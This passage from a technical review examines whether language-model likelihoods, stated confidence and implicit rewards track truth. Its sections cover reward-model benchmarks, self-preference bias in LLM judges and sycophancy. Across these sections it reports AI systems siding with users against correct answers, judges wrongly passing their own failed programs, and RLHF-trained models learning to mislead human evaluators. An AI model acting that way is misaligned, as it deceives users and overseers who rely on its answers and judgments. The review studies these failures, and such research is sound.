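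An explicit reward model doesn't have this problem, because its score depends on the internal representation of the whole response. Paraphrases tend to have similar representations, so their scores change together. Razin and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, an implicit reward trained on one-token responses has exactly 50% accuracy on tokens it hasn't seen, while an explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the representations are well organized.

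The same competition could affect factual answers. A reward that has learned to favor "You will not develop arthritis" might penalize "Knuckle cracking doesn't harm your joints", even if every training label was correct. But this experiment was an extreme case. Its training data contained only eight distinct responses, so the model could rely entirely on their wording.

### Real preference data

The implicit reward was less sensitive to wording with more varied data. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, using six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the rewards on new UltraFeedback pairs, on the same pairs paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and on mathematics and programming pairs. They also trained both kinds on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems with preferred and rejected solutions.

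| Training data | Test | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
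| RewardMATH | General chat and programming | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on general chat, the implicit reward did worse than explicit reward models on chat but about 10 points better on mathematics and programming, where preferences depend heavily on correctness. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Explicit reward models may learn more about what makes a chat response popular, which may help little in judging a proof or a program.

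The results for RewardMATH are more worrying. The implicit reward was almost perfect on new pairs from the same dataset but close to guessing on mathematics from another, so it must have relied on features that separate right from wrong solutions only in RewardMATH. The explicit reward model may not be checking the mathematics either. Its score of 98.8% is so high for such a small model that it suggests the pairs may differ in something easier to detect than correctness, perhaps the style of the solutions.

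In an earlier comparison, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*) found a more consistent advantage for explicit reward models. They trained implicit and explicit reward models on one of three preference datasets, starting from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Mistral 7B, and tested them on that dataset and five others. On new pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons, so neither kind had a clear advantage. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The gap was modest, with the implicit reward's accuracy dropping by 3% on average and 7% at most.

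Mixing datasets changes both the prompts and the responses, so Lin and colleagues tested the two changes separately. In one test, they trained the rewards on summaries of Reddit posts and evaluated them on summaries of news articles. In the other, they took prompts from the same source as in training but used responses written by a different model. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

The two studies disagree about which reward does better on unfamiliar data, probably because they tested on different kinds. Lin and colleagues mostly trained on one set of conversations, summaries or answers to questions and tested on another, and they list programming and reasoning among the uses they did not cover. Both studies found the explicit reward model better on at least some new data from ordinary conversation. The implicit reward did better only in the tests on mathematics and programming,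 and only after training on chat.

### Correct content in a less attractive style

In most preference datasets, better responses also look better, so a high accuracy doesn't show which of the two a reward has learned. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, separated them. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a correct response and one with an error. Each response then appeared in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives three kinds of test:

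- In easy pairs, the correct response has the more elaborate style.
- In normal pairs, both responses have the same style.
- In hard pairs, the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

If a reward depended only on how elaborate a response was, with more elaborate responses scoring higher, its accuracy would be 100% on easy pairs, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. In an example from Liu and colleagues about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition, an explicit reward model gave a correct sentence a score of 4.48. The score was 4.47 when the sentence wrongly named "entanglement" instead, and 4.66 for a longer version of the wrong sentence.

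| Model | Type of reward | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Explicit | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | Implicit | 86.9% | 66.7% | 37.7% |
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct | Implicit | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the highest average score among nearly 40 rewards, but it did worse than guessing when style favored the wrong answer. Tülu 2 followed the same pattern. SOLAR did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which suggests that its apparent robustness comes from a preference for short, plain responses. That preference would also cause errors whenever the right answer was the longer one.

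The overall scores are an imperfect measure of correctness because they include safety, where the "correct" response to a harmful request is a refusal. Tülu 2 DPO scored 85.4% on safety and 66.4% on factual chat. It scored only 51.4% on mathematics and 51.8% on programming, so its implicit reward gave almost no information about which response was right in those two subjects.

Liu and colleagues also compared explicit and implicit rewards trained on the same data. The implicit reward was better on all four datasets, contrary to what Lin and colleagues found. They then left out the reference model, which turns the implicit reward into the tuned model's plain log-likelihood:

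| Training data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward | Tuned likelihood alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic conversations | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

The tuned likelihood averaged 50.1% accuracy, no better than guessing, while the implicit reward averaged 59.6%. Subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood removes much of the penalty for length, since both models assign long responses low probability, and also some of the effect of familiar wording. The gap matches the theory's prediction and shows that results for a model's likelihood don't automatically apply to its implicit reward. The advantage over explicit reward models is less certain, because it comes from a single reference model, Tülu 2 13B.

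### Implicit rewards trained on correct solutions

If the formula can track correctness, replacing preference labels with correctness labels should make it useful for judging solutions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, using 33,000 mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem, and an automatic check compared their final answers with the known answers. The best-performing version then used DPO to train on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution.

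The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it also gives each step of a solution its own score. Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after a given step equals a kind of average of the final reward over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the solution. With $r$ for the final reward and $q_t$ for the running total after step $t$,

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t\right]$$

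This follows because $e^{r/\beta}$ is the tuned probability of the solution divided by its reference probability. This ratio is the product of the ratio for the solution so far and the ratio for the rest. The ratio for the rest averages exactly 1 over continuations sampled from the reference model, because the average reduces to the sum of the tuned model's probabilities over all continuations, which is 1.

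To test the scores, Yuan and colleagues had three models write up to 64 solutions to each problem in a set of 500. They rated each solution by its lowest-scoring step and kept the one with the highest rating. For comparison, they did the same with the likelihoods of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before the new training.

| Model that wrote the solutions | One solution | Best of 64, original likelihood | Best of 64, implicit reward |
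|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 18.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6% | 52.2% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.2% | 71.0% | 72.2% |

Training on correctness helped in every case. But the original likelihoods of a released, preference-tuned model accounted for much of the gain, and for nearly all of it with the 70-billion-parameter model's solutions. This agrees with Zenn and Geiping's earlier finding that likelihood separates right from wrong answers to the same question better in mathematics than elsewhere.

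Leaving out the reference model after training made little difference here. The highest-scoring of 64 solutions was correct 27.8%, 57.6% and 73.2% of the time for the three models. In *RM-Bench*, the same change lowered scores by 6 to 14 points. A likely reason for the smaller effect here is that one model's solutions to the same mathematics problem are similar in length and style, so the reference model has less to correct for.

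Again, a model could judge solutions well without being good at writing them. The best judge, a version of Llama trained with DPO, solved 25.8% of the problems itself, down from 45.2% before training. KTO, which trains on individual solutions instead of pairs, raised the model's own accuracy slightly, to 46.6%, but produced the worst judge.

### Finding the wrong step

Choosing the best of several solutions tests only whether the reward ranks whole solutions well, not whether a low step score marks the step with the mistake. The formula for the running total doesn't show this either, because it holds for any two language models, however they were trained.

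Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that the usual training leaves step scores largely undetermined. Suppose a three-step solution goes wrong at the second step and the training loss favors a total reward of −1. Step scores of (0, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) both add up to −1, so they give the same loss, but only the first set identifies the mistake.

Their remedy keeps the log ratio as the reward but trains the average reward so far, after every token, to predict whether the solution will end in a correct answer. The labels still come only from final answers. The researchers compared this with the standard implicit reward and an explicit reward model on ProcessBench, which tests how well models locate mistakes in written solutions. Results are F1 scores out of 100, where higher is more accurate.

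| Starting model | Best-of-N accuracy: standard → changed target | Locating mistakes: standard → changed target | Locating mistakes: explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.1% → 28.1% | 25.4 → 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.7% → 46.8% | 42.2 → 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.4% → 8.6% | 27.9 → 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3% → 20.7% | 30.0 → 38.3 | 37.7 |

Changing the training target barely affected the ranking of whole solutions in three of the four models, but it made the reward much better at locating mistakes in all but the largest model. With the new target, the implicit reward matched or beat the explicit one in every case. The standard reward's weakness at locating mistakes therefore came largely from its training target, not from the use of a likelihood ratio.

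The test solutions also had a different format. All the rewards were trained on solutions with labeled stages such as "assess" and "verify", which ProcessBench doesn't use. The standard reward may have failed partly because it had learned that format, much as the reward for agreement had learned particular words.

Step scores also serve as rewards for training other models, as in PRIME (2025), which keeps updating an implicit reward during reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues compared PRIME with rewarding only correct final answers, PRIME did better with the two Qwen models and slightly worse with the two Llama models.

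Gao and colleagues also changed the training target but kept the same formula. Qwen3 0.6B was better at locating mistakes when the early parts of each solution had more weight (40.1, compared with 37.2 when the late parts had more weight). Giving more weight to the late parts made it better at choosing among whole solutions to a set of 500 problems, raising its accuracy from 43.1% to 46.5%.

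## Tests that separate truth from approval and familiar wording

On ordinary questions, the correct answer is usually also the familiar one and the one raters approve of, so a high likelihood could reflect any of the three. Researchers can separate them by keeping an answer's content fixed and changing something else, such as its apparent author, its wording or how confident it sounds.

For example, "You will not develop arthritis from it" is equally true whether the user or the model writes it, so truth can't explain a difference in score between the two versions.

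A score that rises with familiar wording can still carry information about truth. Suppose right answers in unfamiliar words score 0.5 and wrong ones 0.3, and familiar wording adds 0.3 to both. Right answers still score higher than wrong ones that are equally familiar, but a wrong answer in familiar words (0.6) scores higher than a right one in unfamiliar words (0.5).

Only some of these experiments measured the likelihood of an answer. Others measured a model's stated confidence, or ratings from people, reward models or other language models.

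### The same answer from the model or the user

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six tuned models MMLU questions, each with one of its four options as the answer. They placed the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They then measured the model's confidence in that answer by the probability of "true", a percentage or a phrase, as in their comparison with base models.

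Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The average gap was 16 points for the probability of "true", 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. Moving the answer to the user's turn also improved calibration. These are the average ECEs implied by their results:

| Measure of confidence | Base models | Tuned, answer in the model's turn | Tuned, answer in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
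| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

The change closed about half of the gap between tuned and base models for the probability of "true", and more than closed the gap for phrases.

Some of this improvement was almost inevitable, because the models were so overconfident that almost anything that lowered their confidence would lower ECE, whether or not it improved the ranking. Only one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was between 198% and 315% for answers in the model's turn and between 135% and 243% for those in the user's turn. However, one group of wrong answers had confidence near zero in the user's turn and up to 60% in the model's, so the ranking may have improved too.

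The gap also appeared on questions without listed options. On grade-school mathematics, the probability of "true" was 20 points higher for answers in the model's turn, and on *TruthfulQA* it was 9 points higher. On the original multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 8 points. The gap varied a lot between models and measures, and was less than 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B's percentages.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models treat their own answers as reliable because they would have answered differently if unsure. That would be reasonable for an answer the model chose, but the multiple-choice test put all four options in the model's turn, so appearing there was no evidence that an option was right.

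All three measures depend on the model's verdict on an answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the likelihood of the answer itself has a similar bias.

In the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the user only presented a question with an answer and didn't express any belief in it, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with findings of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Fanous and colleagues found that models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after users disagreed.

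A label can have a similar effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rate the selections on a seven-point scale. All the selections used sentences from the same list, so none had a distinctive writing style. The same selection scored about 0.4 points higher when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled "another language model", regardless of who had made it. These ratings have no correct answers, so they show that the claimed author biases scores but not how it affects judgments of truth.

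*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every model judging medical answers ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%.

### The same question in different words

The right answer to a question doesn't depend on its phrasing, so ideally a model's probabilities wouldn't either. Cox, Xu and colleagues tested this with the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B in *Mapping from Meaning* (2025). They took 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and Natural Questions and sampled 12 answers per question, either all from one phrasing or spread over several. For example, one phrasing might ask who succeeded Arthur Balfour as prime minister, and another who held the office after him.

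Cox and colleagues represented the answers as vectors, so that answers with similar meanings were close together. They then split the total variance into variance within each phrasing and variance between phrasings. The share between phrasings measures how sensitive the model is to wording:

$$\rho = \frac{U_{\text{between}}}{U_{\text{between}} + U_{\text{within}}}$$

Even a model whose answers didn't depend on wording would have a ratio above zero, because small samples differ by chance. With six answers to each of two phrasings, the ratio would be about 16.7% by chance alone.

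| | Trivia, base | Trivia, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance between two phrasings | 34.0% | 38.0% | 25.5% | 32.1% |
| AUROC, 12 answers to one phrasing | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| AUROC, two answers to each of six phrasings | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

Both models were sensitive to phrasing, the chat model more so. But the ratio of between-phrasing variance to total variance can rise even when phrasing has no larger effect. If the variance is 2 between phrasings and 8 within them, the ratio is 20%. If tuning then halves the variance within phrasings and leaves the variance between them unchanged, the ratio rises to 33%. Tuned models tend to concentrate their probability on fewer answers, so this could account for some of the difference between the two models.

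The AUROCs, which measure how well a small spread of answers predicts that the model is right, are better evidence. Using six phrasings instead of one hardly helped the base model, but it raised the chat model's AUROC by 0.044 and 0.050, about half of its gap to the base model. So the chat model's consistency on a single phrasing was partly a response to that phrasing and overstated how reliable the answer was.

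Sampled answers estimate a model's probabilities, so this result concerns the likelihood of meanings, not of exact wordings. It comes from one pair of small models from 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo also had a higher AUROC with more phrasings, but Cox and colleagues had no base version to compare it with.

### Synonyms that compete for probability

Changing the wording of an answer affects its likelihood even in base models. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", and a wrong one is "puddle". A model that hasn't seen the options may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't among them, and leave very little for "whirlpool bath".

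In another of their examples, the question is which North American country has the most people. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" but gave "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada". "USA" and "U.S. of A." are the same answer, but "U.S. of A." is a much rarer wording.

Their remedy is to divide the likelihood of each option by its likelihood after a short generic phrase, such as "the answer is:", without the question:

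$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\text{generic}})}$$

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the generic phrase, while "puddle" has probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0002. "Puddle" is more likely after the question, but its ratio is 10, compared with 100 for "whirlpool bath". This score, like the implicit reward, compares two likelihoods of the same text, which removes some of the effect of familiar wording.

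With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61% to 67% on CommonsenseQA. On ARC-Easy, another science set, it lowered accuracy from 74% to 63%. Dividing out familiarity can therefore remove useful information, perhaps because correct answers are often familiar.

Holtzman and colleagues also eliminated the competition in one dataset, which asks about causes and effects. A typical item asks whether a bar closed because "it was crowded" or because "it was 3am". They scored the words "the bar closed" after each explanation, rather than scoring the explanations themselves. The scored text was then the same for both options, and all the scoring methods did well.

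Later work showed that competition matters much less when the model can see the options. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) calculated when competition could change a model's choice. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 remains for all other text. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be 0.45, and the model would still choose "whirlpool bath". With the options and two worked examples in the prompt, competition could have affected at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' choices on each of three datasets. The correction by Holtzman and colleagues generally lowered accuracy for models that benefited from seeing the options.

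Competition between synonyms is therefore a minor problem when a tuned model chooses from a list, but it still matters for free-form answers, where a low likelihood may only mean that the model would have used other words. Grouping answers by meaning avoids this problem, but using the implicit reward doesn't, as its failure on paraphrases showed.

### Judges that favor familiar text

Developers often use language models as judges to compare systems and to label preference data. If a judge gives higher ratings to text it assigns high probability, tuning on its labels will reward familiar wording as well as correctness.

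Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether model judges favor predictable text, using pairs of chatbot responses that people had already compared. For six open models, they sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity under the judge and checked how often the judge and the human raters chose each response. The human choices serve as a control because predictable text may also be better. Four of the six models favored low-perplexity text more strongly than people did. Whether the judge had written one of the responses made little difference for those models, so their apparent preference for their own work may be a preference for predictable text.

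GPT-4 had the strongest preference for its own responses. It agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its response, but on only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other response. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test whether familiarity explained this because they couldn't get perplexities from GPT-4, but they found the same pattern in several Llama models.

Later studies suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined a judge that compared answers in different languages. The correlation between perplexity and preference was only −0.3 to −0.4, and the judge favored English over Chinese even when the difference in perplexity was the same. In *Who Judges Matters*, accounting for likelihood reduced the judge's preference for its own model family, but the preference remained statistically significant. Differences in quality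 don't seem to explain this preference, because adding human raters' verdicts to the analysis didn't reduce it.

Language models acting as judges can favor their own work even when the criteria are objective. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) asked models whether programs would pass particular tests and compared their verdicts with the real results. When its own program had failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly judged it a pass 38% of the time, compared with 2% for programs by unrelated models. Some of this gap arises because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. But when programs by GPT-5 and a similarly capable model had both failed the same test, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to judge its own a pass.

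Pombal and colleagues also grouped outputs by perplexity under nine open-weight judges. Among the most predictable quarter of programs, the judges were still about 1.5 times as likely to wrongly pass a program when it was their own. For the most predictable outputs in instruction following and medical chat, this ratio was close to 1, consistent with the familiarity explanation. Estimates for less predictable outputs were mostly too uncertain to be useful.

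These results are about ratings, and the judge's likelihood is a possible cause of them. *Who Judges Matters* recommends a direct test that makes a response more or less predictable while keeping its quality the same.

### Reward models and stated confidence

Raters may also approve of answers that sound confident. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give such answers higher scores. They took pairs of preferred and rejected responses, made two copies of each response, and added a random confidence score to the end of each copy, from 7 to 10 in one and from 0 to 3 in the other. The system prompt explained the scale.

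An explicit reward model and the implicit reward of Tülu 2 DPO 7B both clearly favored the copy of a response with the higher confidence score. This preference is reasonable for good responses but not for bad ones, yet both rewards showed it for rejected responses too. When the rejected response had a high score and the preferred one a low score, both rewards ranked the rejected response higher much more often than they did without the scores.

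For the implicit reward, we can work out exactly what this test measures. If $y$ is the response and $c$ the confidence statement after it, then

$$\hat r(x, y, c) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x, y)}$$

The first term is the same for both copies, so it cancels when we compare them. The result therefore means preference tuning raised the likelihood of "Confidence: 9" relative to "Confidence: 2". It doesn't show whether the likelihood of the response itself became a better or worse guide to truth.

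This fits another of their findings, that models tuned with RLHF or DPO stated higher confidence than the same models before preference tuning. It could explain why stated confidence is often too high, but overconfident token probabilities need a separate explanation, such as the effect of a small $\beta$ described earlier.

### Agreeable and convincing errors

Raters could also teach a model falsehoods if they prefer responses that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. They also found that people and reward models preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one "a non-negligible fraction of the time", though both may usually have preferred the correct response.

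*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reviews 2025 studies in which users rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality, were more willing to use them again, and considered sycophantic models less biased.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyzes three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. These results suggest that a preference for agreement is partly a preference for truth, since a user who is right should get agreement.

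These studies measured what raters favor and what models write, not likelihoods. The connection to likelihood comes from the theory of RLHF, in which rewarding agreeable errors would make them more likely.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. After RLHF, the share of answers they approved rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the reward model, although the model's accuracy barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, approval rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. In a programming task, approval rose by 14 points,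 again with little change in correctness.

Flaws in training make the results for the story questions much less convincing. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models received none of the story during this training. The model therefore had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly, and its rewards could depend only on how persuasive its argument sounded.

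Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with one of the two reward models, the one trained on ordinary human preferences between chatbot responses. This time, they gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they still consider it plausible that optimizing for human feedback can teach models to mislead people.

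### Approval as evidence of truth

The corrected experiment is also evidence that approval can track truth. The reward came from human preferences, with no answer key, but training on it made the model's answers correct much more often. This happened only when the reward model could compare the answer with the story.

Leng and colleagues provide similar evidence. Without the added confidence scores, both rewards they tested usually ranked the preferred response higher. They also corrected the bias by training a reward model to favor high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones, using preference labels but no correct answers. After RLHF with this reward model, stated confidence was better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than after standard RLHF. This would probably not have worked if the preferences had been unrelated to correctness.

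In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with whether a program was correct. If half of the programs were correct and evaluators approved half of all programs, that correlation would mean they approved about 75% of the correct programs and 25% of the incorrect ones. The evidence ratio for approval would then be about 3, so approval would raise the chance that a program was correct from 50% to about 75%.

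Approval can also become evidence against an answer. In the story task, evaluators were wrong 43% of the time before RLHF with one of the reward models and 58.5% of the time afterwards. If about half of the model's answers were right, an error rate above 50% means that evaluators approved wrong answers more often than right ones. This training had the flaws that Chandna and colleagues found, so the 58.5% error rate shows what can happen when neither the reward model nor a hurried evaluator can check an answer properly.

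## What happens when other systems rely on these signals

Developers can use likelihood, confidence and implicit reward in larger systems to accept only answers that score above a threshold, choose among several answers, or train a model on the answers that score best. A bad threshold lets individual wrong answers through, while training on a bad score also changes the model that computes the next scores.

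### Keeping a threshold after changing the model

Suppose a company answers factual questions with the base version of Mistral-7B. It accepts answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 and sends the rest to a person. On the questions that Huang and colleagues used, it would accept 2,475 answers, of which 3.9% would be wrong. If it switched to the tuned version and kept the same threshold, it would accept 5,499, of which 24.8% would be wrong.

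The switch would send staff about 3,000 fewer questions, but whether it is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the base version earns 2,281 points and the tuned version 2,767. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, the base version still earns 1,990, but the tuned version loses 1,331. The two versions score the same when a wrong answer loses about 1.4 points.

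This result is calculated from benchmark counts, not observed in a deployed system. A small check would usually catch the problem. Staff who checked a random sample of 20 accepted answers would find at most one error 82% of the time with the base version, but only about 3% of the time with the tuned one.

Choosing a new threshold might not bring the error rate back to 3.9%, since a stricter cutoff made the tuned model's accepted answers only slightly more accurate. Huang and colleagues also tried five remedies that need no retraining, using Llama 3 8B Instruct and 4,422 questions:

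| Remedy | Confident errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to express uncertainty | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Asking the model to reconsider its answer | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Rejecting answers with high entropy | 4.8% | 97.0% |
| Checking agreement among ten samples | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| Contrasting the predictions of different layers | 8.3% | 97.1% |

Rejecting answers at random until 3% of the right ones were gone would also remove about 3% of the errors, so the entropy threshold did only slightly better than chance. A stricter threshold might remove more errors in a system where rejecting more right answers is acceptable.

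### Looking up answers when confidence is low

A low score can also trigger a search for information. Xie and colleagues tested this on trivia questions with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model first answers from memory, then judges whether its answer is correct. If the model's probability of "Yes" is below a threshold, the system retrieves documents and the model answers again. The system keeps whichever answer has the higher confidence.

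They compared the released model with the version that they had fine-tuned on correct answers:

| Model | Threshold | Questions looked up | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.10 | 25.0% | 9.1 |
| Released | 0.90 | 30.6% | 10.6 |
| Released | Always look up | 100% | 17.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.10 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.20 | 19.4% | 8.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.70 | 57.6% | 18.8 |
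| Fine-tuned | Always look up | 100% | 19.8 |

The fine-tuned model got 95% of the possible gain by looking up 58% of the questions. Choosing the same number of questions at random would have given about 58% of the gain. The released model's confidence was also useful, since a quarter of the lookups gave about half of the possible gain.

The main problem with the released model was that raising its threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 barely changed how often it looked things up, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 1. A threshold much closer to 1 might have worked better, since small differences between scores near 1 can still separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. Fine-tuning also improved the ranking on these questions, raising AUROC from 0.829 to 0.908, but the training data included labeled examples from the same benchmark.

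This experiment also shows that improving a model's calibration can make an old threshold less useful. With the threshold at 0.10, the released model looked up 25% of the questions and gained 9.1 points, while the fine-tuned model looked up 1.6% and gained 0.8 points.

### Access to token probabilities

These methods need token probabilities, and Xie and colleagues warn that some commercial interfaces may not provide them. OpenAI's interface did not provide them for o1 and o3-mini when Plaut and colleagues ran their tests.

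Partial access to token probabilities is enough for some purposes. Xie and colleagues read only the 20 most likely tokens and assigned all others zero probability. This works for a "Yes" or "No" verdict, but it can't score an arbitrary answer, because some of the answer's tokens may fall outside the top 20. Users without any token probabilities can sample several answers and measure how often they agree, although agreement is a poor guide to correctness among a tuned model's most confident answers. Computing an implicit reward also requires the reference model, so mostly only developers and users of open-weight models can do it.

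### Weighting votes by probability

A common way to improve accuracy is to have a model solve the same problem many times and take the most frequent final answer, a method called self-consistency or majority voting. If likelihood is evidence of correctness, giving more probable solutions more weight in the vote should help.

Zenn and Geiping tested probability-weighted voting with Qwen3 models on MATH500, GPQA and MMLU. With ordinary low-temperature samples, it often did worse than a plain majority vote. They suggest that this is because probability and correctness are not consistently linked among responses to the same question.

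Weighting can also throw away most of the votes. As in the earlier example of likelihood-weighted semantic entropy, a single long solution can get nearly all the weight, even if several others agree on a different answer.

### Keeping only the most confident solutions

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, report better results from discarding low-confidence solutions before the vote. Their method, DeepConf, doesn't use the likelihood of the written text. At each position, it takes the $k$ most likely tokens and averages their negative log-probabilities:

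$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

Here $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token at position $i$. When $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. A high score means the model strongly favored a few tokens, even if it wrote a less likely one.

A long solution can go wrong in one place while confidence stays high in most of the text, so averaging confidence over the whole solution may hide the mistake. Fu and colleagues therefore also scored solutions by confidence in their lowest-confidence stretches or in their last 2,048 tokens. They sampled 512 solutions per problem from a larger pool, kept the tenth with the highest confidence (about 51), and weighted those solutions' votes by confidence.

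Averaged over four mathematics competitions, and for the first two models also over GPQA, their results are:

| Model | One solution | Majority vote | Votes weighted by average confidence | Most confident tenth, by last 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B | 72.2% | 80.9% | 80.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.2% | 78.8% | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 84.6% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

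Weighting alone changed almost nothing, which fits Zenn and Geiping's result. Filtering helped, but mostly for DeepSeek 8B, a Qwen3 model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, filtering raised that model's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9%, or about four problems. It lowered GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%, or about one problem.

Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to overconfidence on problems the model gets wrong. If the most confident tenth of its solutions share a mistake, keeping only those can overturn a correct majority. They suggest keeping the most confident 90% as a safer choice, but this usually changed the result of the vote very little.

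*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also tested scores of this kind, with 128 solutions per problem. It reports that the scores changed the results of majority voting only slightly, except when the filter kept a tenth of the solutions.

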